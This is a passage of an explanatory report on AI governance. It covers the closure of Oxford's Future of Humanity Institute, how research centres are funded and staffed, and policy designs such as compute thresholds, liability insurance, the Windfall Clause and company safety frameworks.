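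The university's short statement called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers and gave no reason. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report on the academic philosophy blog Daily Nous, attributed the closure to decisions by the faculty. Some newspapers focused on the institute's ideas instead. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* stressed its part in developing effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. A dispute over administration would explain the sequence of events without reference to these ideas, though both have fierce critics. The faculty seems never to have published its own account. Money alone did not protect the institute, which had attracted what was then the largest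 donation in the faculty's history.

Oxford still works on the subject through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which is housed in the Oxford Martin School, the body that had paid for Bostrom's first years. Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, lead the initiative together. Its largest known grant, made in March 2025, was £4,251,555 (then about $5.4 million) over four years, or a little over £1 million a year, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The grant pays for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics to do technical work, such as finding ways to measure what an AI system can do. The same funder had paid for most of the old institute's expansion.

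### University, non-profit or commission

Governments also commission their own groups to advise them. The best-known such group in AI wrote the International AI Safety Report, which began with the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the group's 96 experts. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) considers the report the best summary of evidence available to policymakers. California's governor similarly commissioned a working group, which led to the state's frontier AI law.

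| | University unit | Independent non-profit | Commissioned expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Future of Humanity Institute | GovAI | International AI Safety Report |
| Access to government | By invitation, to give evidence or a briefing | By invitation, helped by former staff in government | Governments ask for the work and expect to receive it |
| Academic freedom | Staff choose their topics, but the faculty influences who gets a job | No faculty above it, but donors can decline to renew | Experts choose the words, but the commission sets the question |
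| Hiring speed | Slow | As fast as money and the board allow | Fast for experts who keep their old jobs, slow for a large international panel |
| Survival | As long as the host agrees (19 years) | As long as donors pay (since 2021) | Until delivery, unless governments renew it |

A university's name helps researchers gain access to policymakers. *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, the University of Oxford's case study for the 2021 national research assessment, lists several occasions when a parliamentary body heard from the institute and then made a related recommendation. In March 2016, for instance, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, which went on to recommend a standing commission on AI. These examples show that the institute had access to Parliament, but the committee could only make recommendations. Oxford also had a financial incentive to show impact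 in the case study, because universities receive public money partly according to the impact they can demonstrate.

In 2026, researchers from the Oxford initiative briefed MPs on Britain's dependence on foreign AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* says a Commons committee's conclusions "closely echo" the research. The briefing took place one day before the committee published its report, so it is unlikely to have shaped the report, although the committee may have known about the research from elsewhere.

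Academic freedom at Oxford was incomplete. Nobody told Bostrom's staff what to conclude, but the panels that appointed them included members of other faculties, who wanted a record of conventional publications. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose home discipline was not philosophy. This was a serious handicap for a centre on AI, which needed computer scientists and lawyers at least as much as philosophers. The institute mostly offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. Short contracts let it take risks on unusual people, but gave them little of the job security that lets a professor displease a funder.

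GovAI can hire whom it likes, but its staff have no tenure. A commissioned group has the least control over its future. Bommasani compares what two American vice presidents said at the AI summits, the meetings of governments and companies that led to the international report. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. If experts depend on such meetings for their commission, their client may lose interest before they finish.

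None of the three forms is clearly best for long-term policy. Universities could sensibly take the early, speculative questions, and governments could commission a group once they are ready to legislate. Non-profits are useful in between, when a proposal needs several years of detailed work by people a philosophy faculty would not hire.

### Who pays

Several donors had interests in the industry that the centres wanted to govern. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, five months after the Future of Life Institute awarded his money to the joint centre. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, co-founded CSER and later led the first big investment round in Anthropic, in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, the source of the largest grants at Oxford.

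*Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024), a newspaper account of the closure, presented the institute as a home for ideas that Silicon Valley endorsed. The underlying criticism is that rich technologists paid academics to worry about superintelligence in the distant future, which gave the donors' preoccupations the authority of an old university and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. A centre that depends on a few such donors might also hesitate to propose rules that would cost them money.

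Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in the 1990s, before any of these donors had paid him. According to the University of Oxford's case study, the head of Open Philanthropy named Bostrom's book as one of the things that persuaded him to take AI risk seriously, and the organisation called the institute an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". So the researchers influenced the donor first, and the donor then paid for more of the same research. This can narrow a field without anyone being corrupt, because a foundation that funds people who already agree with it never needs to tell them what to write, and researchers with other views find it harder to get a job.

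Sandberg replies that ordinary academic money steers research too. The institute did its least relevant work when it was poor and had to fit its projects to the available grants. Unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy let its staff choose their own subjects. Open Philanthropy did not always get the work it would have chosen; it had doubts about the 2015 policy projects, for example.

The number of independent funders matters more here than the amount of money. The Leverhulme Trust had no stake in an AI company, and its £10 million let Cambridge study AI without asking a technology billionaire for money. Another Oxford department runs a programme on AI and public policy with support from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, whose money comes from the Lidl supermarkets (Oxford Internet Institute, *Dr Chris Russell*). However, the work closest to the subject of the 2015 proposal has relied heavily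 on one funder for almost a decade, so several centres would shrink at the same time if that funder changed its priorities.

### Where the staff go

Both people hired for the joint centre later joined AI companies. Leike moved to DeepMind, then to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018. Dafoe later left GovAI for DeepMind. GovAI lists all three companies among the employers of its former staff, along with governments and think tanks.

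To show influence on companies, the University of Oxford's case study cites an April 2020 report on how developers can support their claims about safety. The case study says that researchers at the institute "led by Miles Brundage" contributed to the report, and that OpenAI promised to adopt several of its recommendations. The staff list on the case study's first page shows that Brundage left Oxford in August 2018. He was working for OpenAI by the time of the report. Other Oxford researchers did contribute, but OpenAI's promise to follow advice from its own employee is weak evidence that the university influenced it.

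The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to enforcing California's frontier AI law, in November 2026. The guide lists 18 writers and advisers, and footnotes beside six of the names record a change of employer.

| Contributor | Place of work during the project | Employer by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
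| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

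Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body. Within about a year, contributors to the guide had moved to Coefficient Giving, to the agency that receives reports of critical safety incidents under the California law (Chen), and to two companies that have to obey that law (Ball and Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court).

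Such moves raise the worry that people who hope for a job at a company will treat it leniently while they are still supposed to be independent. They may do so without realising it. A researcher may come to see a strict proposal as naive after many conversations with likeable people who would have to carry it out. Companies also pay far more than universities or state agencies can, so people tend to move to companies rather than from them.

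However, somebody has to know how the companies work. Ziosi and colleagues write that AI developers "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", and a rule is easy to evade if its drafters don't know how engineers train and test a model. People with this knowledge are also valuable to an enforcer, because an incident report is only useful if an official can understand it and notice what the company left out. Chen's months of work on the law should help the agency do that. Those who join a company may make it more careful, although outsiders can rarely check whether they do.

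There is no evidence that a future employer influenced the Carnegie guide. According to the footnotes, five of the six had completed their contributions before they moved, and Ziosi began hers at Oxford. Most policy papers disclose less, but the footnotes omit the date on which each person first discussed the new job, which a suspicious reader would want to know. GovAI has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Centres could also require anyone who has advised on a law to wait before joining a company subject to it, though some good people would then refuse to advise.

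### A scientific society instead of a centre

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, has proposed that NeurIPS, the largest conference in AI research, organise the field's scientists and state publicly what they agree on. This advice would not depend on a small circle of experts. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025.

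Bommasani separates three jobs that people often confuse. Universities and companies generate evidence, and the International AI Safety Report gathers it, but when he wrote, nobody was responsible for bringing scientists to agreement where they still differed. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, whose role he had thought too unclear to judge. He suggests starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could appoint a year-round working group, invite papers that try to settle a dispute, and hold public debates with opinion surveys before and after.

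His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses the authors for expertise and geographical balance. The authors seek agreement through discussion rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and dissenters can put their objections on record. Governments review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

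Two of his examples would matter directly to legislators. EU law requires the developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which methods those are. Some researchers also defend compute thresholds, while others reject them as a poor guide to risk. If scientists agreed on either question, a rule would be easier to enforce, because a company could no longer find a respectable expert to support whichever interpretation suited it.

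Many members of NeurIPS would object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani answers that he has chosen questions that depend on technical knowledge, and that whether to regulate AI at all is not one of them. Others think the field is too divided, because some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 while others expect it to be a fairly normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed widely at first, and that people with opposite forecasts can still agree on how to measure something.

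Money would still be a problem under this proposal. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, and that the industry is well represented among its leaders and visitors. He believes the conference can manage this with rules like those that already stop reviewers from judging their friends' papers. That may be optimistic, since a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but a working group on AI policy could hardly exclude everyone with ties to a large developer and still claim to represent the field.

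Bommasani also reports an argument from critics of the climate panel that groups seeking consensus tend to settle on the outcomes they can estimate with some confidence and play down the extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus statement would be more useful on how to test a model next year than on the catastrophes that the Oxford and Cambridge centres set out to prevent.

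## Policy designs from research centres, 2018 to 2024

A centre that hopes to influence a legislature has to make its concern specific enough for a lawyer to draft a law from it. It must decide seven things: which harm to prevent, where someone could intervene, who must do what, which cases are large enough to cover, how to check compliance, what happens to those who break the rule, and who updates the rule when it becomes outdated.

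In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights, the file of parameters needed to run the model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in violation of Meta's terms (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). One concern is that a later leak will give any criminal with a fast computer expert help with nerve agents. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a policy to prevent this would require developers to secure their weights before a leak. The duty would apply only above a certain amount of training compute, which would exempt small models such as a student's. A regulator would pay skilled hackers to try to steal the weights. If they succeeded and the developer left the flaw unfixed for a month, the developer would pay a fine that rises daily. The regulator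 would also revise the list of required precautions every year, because thieves learn new methods.

Meta's terms imposed a duty, but Meta was unlikely to catch whoever posted the file. The early designs from Oxford and Cambridge have similar gaps, and some later designs fill them.

### Misuse and checkable claims

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) mainly describes possible harms. Its 26 contributors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and several other organisations. They sorted possible attacks into digital ones, such as automated email fraud, physical ones, such as drone swarms, and political ones, such as faked video. Most of their recommendations concerned working habits. They advised policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to think about misuse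 before publishing. They also recommended that the whole field borrow from computer security, where companies pay friendly experts to attack their systems (red teaming) and people report flaws in confidence.

This design focuses on publication and relies on researchers to decide for themselves what to withhold. It sets no thresholds, checks or sanctions. That was reasonable in 2018, when most of the harms were still forecasts, but it left nothing to enforce. Some of the practices were adopted. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because of worries about misuse. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, and a year later it made the requirement part of a checklist. Such restraint works only on people who accept it, and many developers have since published the weights of models far stronger than GPT-2.

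*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose recommendations OpenAI promised to adopt, is about whether developers can make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy that outsiders can test. Unlike "We take safety seriously", the statement "An outside team spent 200 hours trying to get bomb-making instructions from the model and failed" is such a claim, provided the team confirms it. The report proposes ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, red teams, rewards for people who find faults, shared records of incidents, and chips that can prove what software they ran.

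A developer can get around these mechanisms by claiming only what it knows it can prove and staying silent about the rest. The report partly acknowledges this limit by treating verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development and stating that the existence and enforcement of laws "matters greatly". Legislatures have since legislated on two of the mechanisms. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and later state laws deal with independent audits. Many developers now voluntarily use red teams and reward people who find faults, while the chips are still mainly a research topic.

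### Standards, reports and licences

Around 2018, Jade Leung said that the Oxford team lacked concrete recommendations. Five years later, when she worked at OpenAI, she was one of the six main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper covers nearly all of the seven decisions.

Anderljung and colleagues are concerned with severe risks to public safety from highly capable models, through misuse or accident. They give three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably stop users from misusing a released model, and the abilities spread. As examples of spreading, they note that DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and that Stanford researchers imitated ChatGPT for less than $600, although later work found the imitation weaker than the original. They warn that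 these examples may not be typical. But if abilities spread even roughly this fast, a rule that starts at release comes late, so they also want duties during development.

Those duties would come from safety standards that experts, companies and consumer representatives would write together and keep revising. The standards would require a developer, at a minimum, to test whether the model had dangerous abilities and whether the developer could control it, let outside experts examine it, restrict its release according to the results, and test again when new information appeared. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release. There was less agreement on how to do this, because the available tests relied heavily on the judgement of whoever ran them.

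The paper describes increasingly strict ways to enforce compliance. The least strict is for companies to certify themselves, which the paper considers probably insufficient. Under a stricter approach, a supervisory authority could demand information, inspect sites, publish the names of offenders, fine them and, for the worst conduct, bar them from the market. American financial regulators already have a strong power of this type, since they can bar individuals from serving as directors of listed companies.

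The strictest option is a licence, which a developer would need before releasing a frontier model, or perhaps even before training one. A licence makes a broken promise to pause easier to detect without hiring many inspectors, because the developer has to bring its evidence to the agency before it can go ahead. With a fine, the agency has to find the breach itself. Drug companies already need approval before they sell. Approval before development is rarer, but the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and it registers and inspects most of those who hold certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues see a similar case for AI because someone can steal a model before its release, and because companies use new models internally first.

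They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing would be justified only if models came close to causing large-scale harm and gentler methods looked inadequate. A government would also need better tests, a procedure for updating the rules and staff who understand the technology. Without expert staff, the regulator would depend on the companies for information and might end up serving them. The remedies they listed include waiting periods before officials can join a company they regulated.

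Licences may favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and the paper's contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper acknowledges that regulation can strengthen dominant companies and suggests subsidies for small developers, which would help with the cost of applying but not with the delay. This concern applies less to the reporting and testing duties, because they don't keep anyone out of the market.

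Governments have enacted the less strict policies. The European Union and California both require developers of the largest models to assess risks and report certain incidents, with fines for violations, but neither requires a licence. China may have the closest existing system to licensing. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public, though a large part of the system's purpose is to censor content.

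### Controlling the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI inspectors count chips, and compares chips with uranium in an appendix.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses so much power that it is hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and engineers can measure how much computation a cluster performs. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a government has few firms to deal with.

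The paper lists twelve ways to use these facts. To give governments more information, developers and cloud companies could report large training runs, and an international registry could record who owns each AI chip, making missing shipments easier to notice. Governments could also steer chips towards beneficial research. The boldest ideas build enforcement into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would stop a buyer from joining thousands of them into one training cluster. Or several parties could each hold a digital key, so that nobody could start a risky training run alone.

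Disabling a chip is a stronger sanction than a fine because it prevents the breach. But whoever can disable chips gains a lot of power, which a government could use against rivals or critics. Sastry and colleagues list this danger along with threats to privacy and trade secrets. They would exempt small-scale computing, add legal safeguards and reserve such controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. Their paper catalogues options, and its 19 contributors differ considerably on which would be desirable.

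President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American export rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by their connection speed. Nvidia got around that limit by designing a slower-connecting version of its leading chip for China, and a year later officials dropped the criterion and tightened others. In 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to require exported chips to report their location. No international chip registry exists. GovAI still lists compute governance as one of its four main research questions.

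### How a compute threshold erodes

Some of these designs depend on a compute threshold, which better algorithms gradually undermine. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, an ability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ ÷ *gᵗ*

after *t* years. For an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a threefold gain each year, the requirement after two years is 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

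| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model with abilities that once took 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, could fall below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 25 months. That rate is realistic. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its range was five to 14 months, or a gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the gain was about four times a year. These are averages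 for general performance, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a specific dangerous ability falls at the same pace.

Developers also increasingly improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer when it answers. A threshold that counts only training compute entirely misses the computing done at answer time. Some small systems are dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues describe a narrow drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked for them. They deliberately exclude such programs from their definition of frontier AI and leave them to other laws.

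A fixed threshold also covers more models than lawmakers intended. As companies spend more on training, models well behind the frontier cross it, and their developers have to do paperwork meant for the leaders. Lowering the threshold to account for gains in efficiency would make this worse. Sara Hooker, one of the contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in 2024 that the way governments were then using compute thresholds was shortsighted and likely to fail.

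Lennart Heim, a lead contributor to the compute paper, and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year as a first filter. On this view, crossing the threshold should trigger a closer look at the model, and the results should decide which precautions the developer has to take. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and the result leaves little room for dispute.

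The defence works well for duties to report and test, where a false alarm wastes some money and time, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. Erosion matters less for some risks than for others. By the time an ability takes only a ninth of the compute, regulators will have seen it in larger models for two years, and hospitals, banks and software companies may have prepared for it. But help with a biological weapon is as dangerous from a cheap model as from an expensive one, and far more people can train the cheap one. For risks like that, a legislature needs a test of the ability itself and an official with the power to change the threshold.

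### Liability with compulsory insurance

A different approach is to let developers choose their own safety measures but make them pay for any resulting harm. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they would claim from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. Liability would also be capped, and the developer would have to buy insurance to cover it.

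Insurance is needed because, as with fines, a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million, so it has too little reason to spend on safety. If the law requires it to insure against the full amount, the premium has to be at least $100 million a year. The insurer then has money at stake before anything goes wrong and can offer a lower premium to a developer that takes better precautions. It can also change the premium every year without waiting for a legislature.

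Trout's model is nuclear power, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers the closest parallel to frontier AI. Since 1957 the Price–Anderson Act has limited what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. In Europe, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention calls for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor stands and €300 million from the member states together. Compensation after the Fukushima accident of 2011 has been many times that €1.5 billion total. Victims or taxpayers bear losses above the cap. In the example above, a cap of $20 billion would cut the minimum premium to $20 million and bring back the original problem.

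*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an optimistic assessment of a compulsory insurance scheme. Insurers often prefer to wait for claims and then adjust their prices. This would be ruinous with a few very large customers and catastrophic risks, so they would have to study the dangers in advance. The paper predicts that premiums would be high but affordable for the leading developers. Universities and small companies might not be able to pay them.

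The main doubt is whether anyone can price the risk. Nuclear reactors have had few serious accidents, but engineers know what a meltdown is and can model the steps that lead to one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that insurers and developers might not agree on what counts as an AI incident. Causation would also be harder to prove if a criminal used one company's model through another company's product. Exclusive liability settles whom to sue, but the victim still has to show that the model made a difference. Insurance is probably better suited to large losses that the courts and the insurer would survive than to the extinction scenarios that first worried researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. Trout himself presents insurance as an aid to regulation, not a substitute for it.

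Compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers remains a proposal. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its draft directive on AI liability. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software, so a person injured by a faulty AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance.

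### The Windfall Clause

The 2015 applicants wanted policies for the benefits of AI as well as its risks. The best-known design for sharing the benefits is a contract in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined it in *The Windfall Clause*, a short paper from the Oxford governance programme, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set it out in full in a report of the same name. OpenAI was one of the report's several funders.

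"The Windfall Clause" (2020) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a threshold, because AI might replace most human labour while a few firms collect the proceeds. The money could support people in any country who lost their jobs, whereas a tax mainly benefits citizens of the country that collects it. The threshold is a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so it rises as the world gets richer. The illustrative schedule works like an income tax, applying each rate only to the profit within its bracket.

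| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

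When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company with enough profit to owe anything. The small payments in the second bracket have a legal purpose, because a company that has been paying for years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant the promise seriously.

A windfall clause, in which a company promises to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, costs less to sign early, while such profits still look unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, and a flat 10% a year gives about $1.1 billion. It depends even more on the chance of a windfall. A 10% chance would make the cost ten times as high, so the companies most likely to earn a windfall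 have the most reason not to sign.

The distributor, which would receive the company's money and pass it on, would be the other party to the contract and could sue if the company refused to pay. To make the contract binding, the distributor would promise something in return, such as setting up the charitable programmes and publicising the company's gifts. American courts also tend to enforce pledges to charity without anything in return. In one version, every living person would be an equal beneficiary of a trust and could hold its trustees to account, but the trust itself would collect from the company. Shareholders who challenged the payments would probably fail, because the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, would give them only about three years from the signing to do so.

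O'Keefe and colleagues address several ways a company could evade the contract. The contract can count the profits of subsidiaries, and a company that sells its AI to an outsider has to count the price as profit. They also worry that a company this rich might overwhelm the courts. One remedy they suggest is giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation.

A law student's post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, argues that a company's promise to share its windfall would be hard to enforce in English law. A company close to a windfall could sell its technology early to a buyer unaware of the promise. The court would not undo the sale, and a judge who thought the windfall was "remote speculation" would award little or no compensation. Even a sympathetic court would normally award only what the body meant to distribute the money had lost. If the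 company would owe $488 billion and expected a 30% chance of losing in court, breaking the promise would cost it about $146 billion on average, plus legal fees. To deter the breach, the penalty would have to be more than three times the debt, but English courts strike out contractual penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's interest.

This objection is strongest before the profits arrive. Once the company has earned them and owes a definite sum, the distributor can claim an ordinary debt without proving how likely the windfall was. The post recommends promising shares instead of cash, because a court is more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. Its author shelved the project in 2023 and advised getting an experienced barrister's opinion.

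In the mathematical model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), companies competing to build transformative AI rarely want to withdraw from the clause, even after they learn how strong their rivals are. This is somewhat encouraging, but real managers would also have to consider their shareholders and the specific sum of money at stake, which might make them more likely to withdraw.

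No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on returns, which limited its first investors to 100 times their stake and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received a large shareholding instead. Management and investors were able to renegotiate the cap before it had reduced anyone's returns.

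### Scoring the proposals

Members of Congress and state legislators in the US introduced 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions between 2023 and April 2025, according to a count cited in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a tool for scoring the text of a proposal on five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy.

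Each aim has a list of weighted criteria, 31 in all. Testing, for instance, makes up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection 10%. The tool cuts a document into 200-word passages, uses a language model to measure how close each passage is in meaning to each criterion, and keeps the best match. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, built the tool on 91 policies and tried it on 883 other American documents.

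Carvão and colleagues found that policies overlap a great deal in their aims. The European Union's AI Act scored 61 for safety and 53 for national security. The 20 policies they had chosen as models of safety scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). They attribute the overlap to the policies themselves, since protecting an AI system from hackers serves both aims. This is partly right, but some of the overlap comes from the scoring tool's design, because cybersecurity appears in both lists of criteria. They acknowledge that their method of comparing meanings can compress scores into a narrow range.

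The tool measures what a text is about, not whether it would work. It doesn't distinguish a clause that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption. A bill that requires safety tests and fines companies for skipping them could therefore score about the same for safety as a bill that only encourages the tests. Several of the experts warned that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement over many years, and one wanted every list to include a line for enforcement.

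## Company safety policies and executive orders, 2023 to early 2026

In 2023 President Biden's administration wanted rules for frontier AI but had little hope of getting a law through a divided Congress, so it asked companies for voluntary commitments and issued an executive order. By the end of February 2026, President Trump had revoked the order, and Anthropic had withdrawn what was probably the best-known promise by any AI company.

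### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models before release, guard unreleased weights against theft, share information about risks, and encourage outsiders to report faults. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

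*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the promises into a scoring rubric and applied it to what each of the 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting their weights, where 11 of them scored zero. A zero can mean that a company has weak security or only that it has published nothing about its security, and outsiders can't tell which. The study blames the design of the scheme, because nobody set up a way to monitor the promises or tell the public about them. The wording was also often too vague to settle what would count as keeping a promise. (The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, but does provide for outside auditors.)

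Companies promised more at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, three of them Chinese.

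In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies that had published a safety framework. By November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. This breach is unusually easy to detect because anyone can look for the document, but the companies faced no consequences.

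In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores are less serious than they look. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The more serious finding is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. The scores measure only the documents, and a company with a good framework may still ignore it.

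### From a capability threshold to a decision

A company safety framework consists mainly of promises to take certain precautions if a model can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did much to popularise the idea.

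One danger is that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic's threshold is significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, staff had to fully assess a model whenever its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made since training. They had to make a positive case that the model was still well short of the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, including programs that screen questions and answers for weapons content and better protection of the weights against theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead.

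Anthropic first applied these stricter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it could not show that it had. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing is not enough to show that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials with human volunteers give better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models become available before the results are ready.

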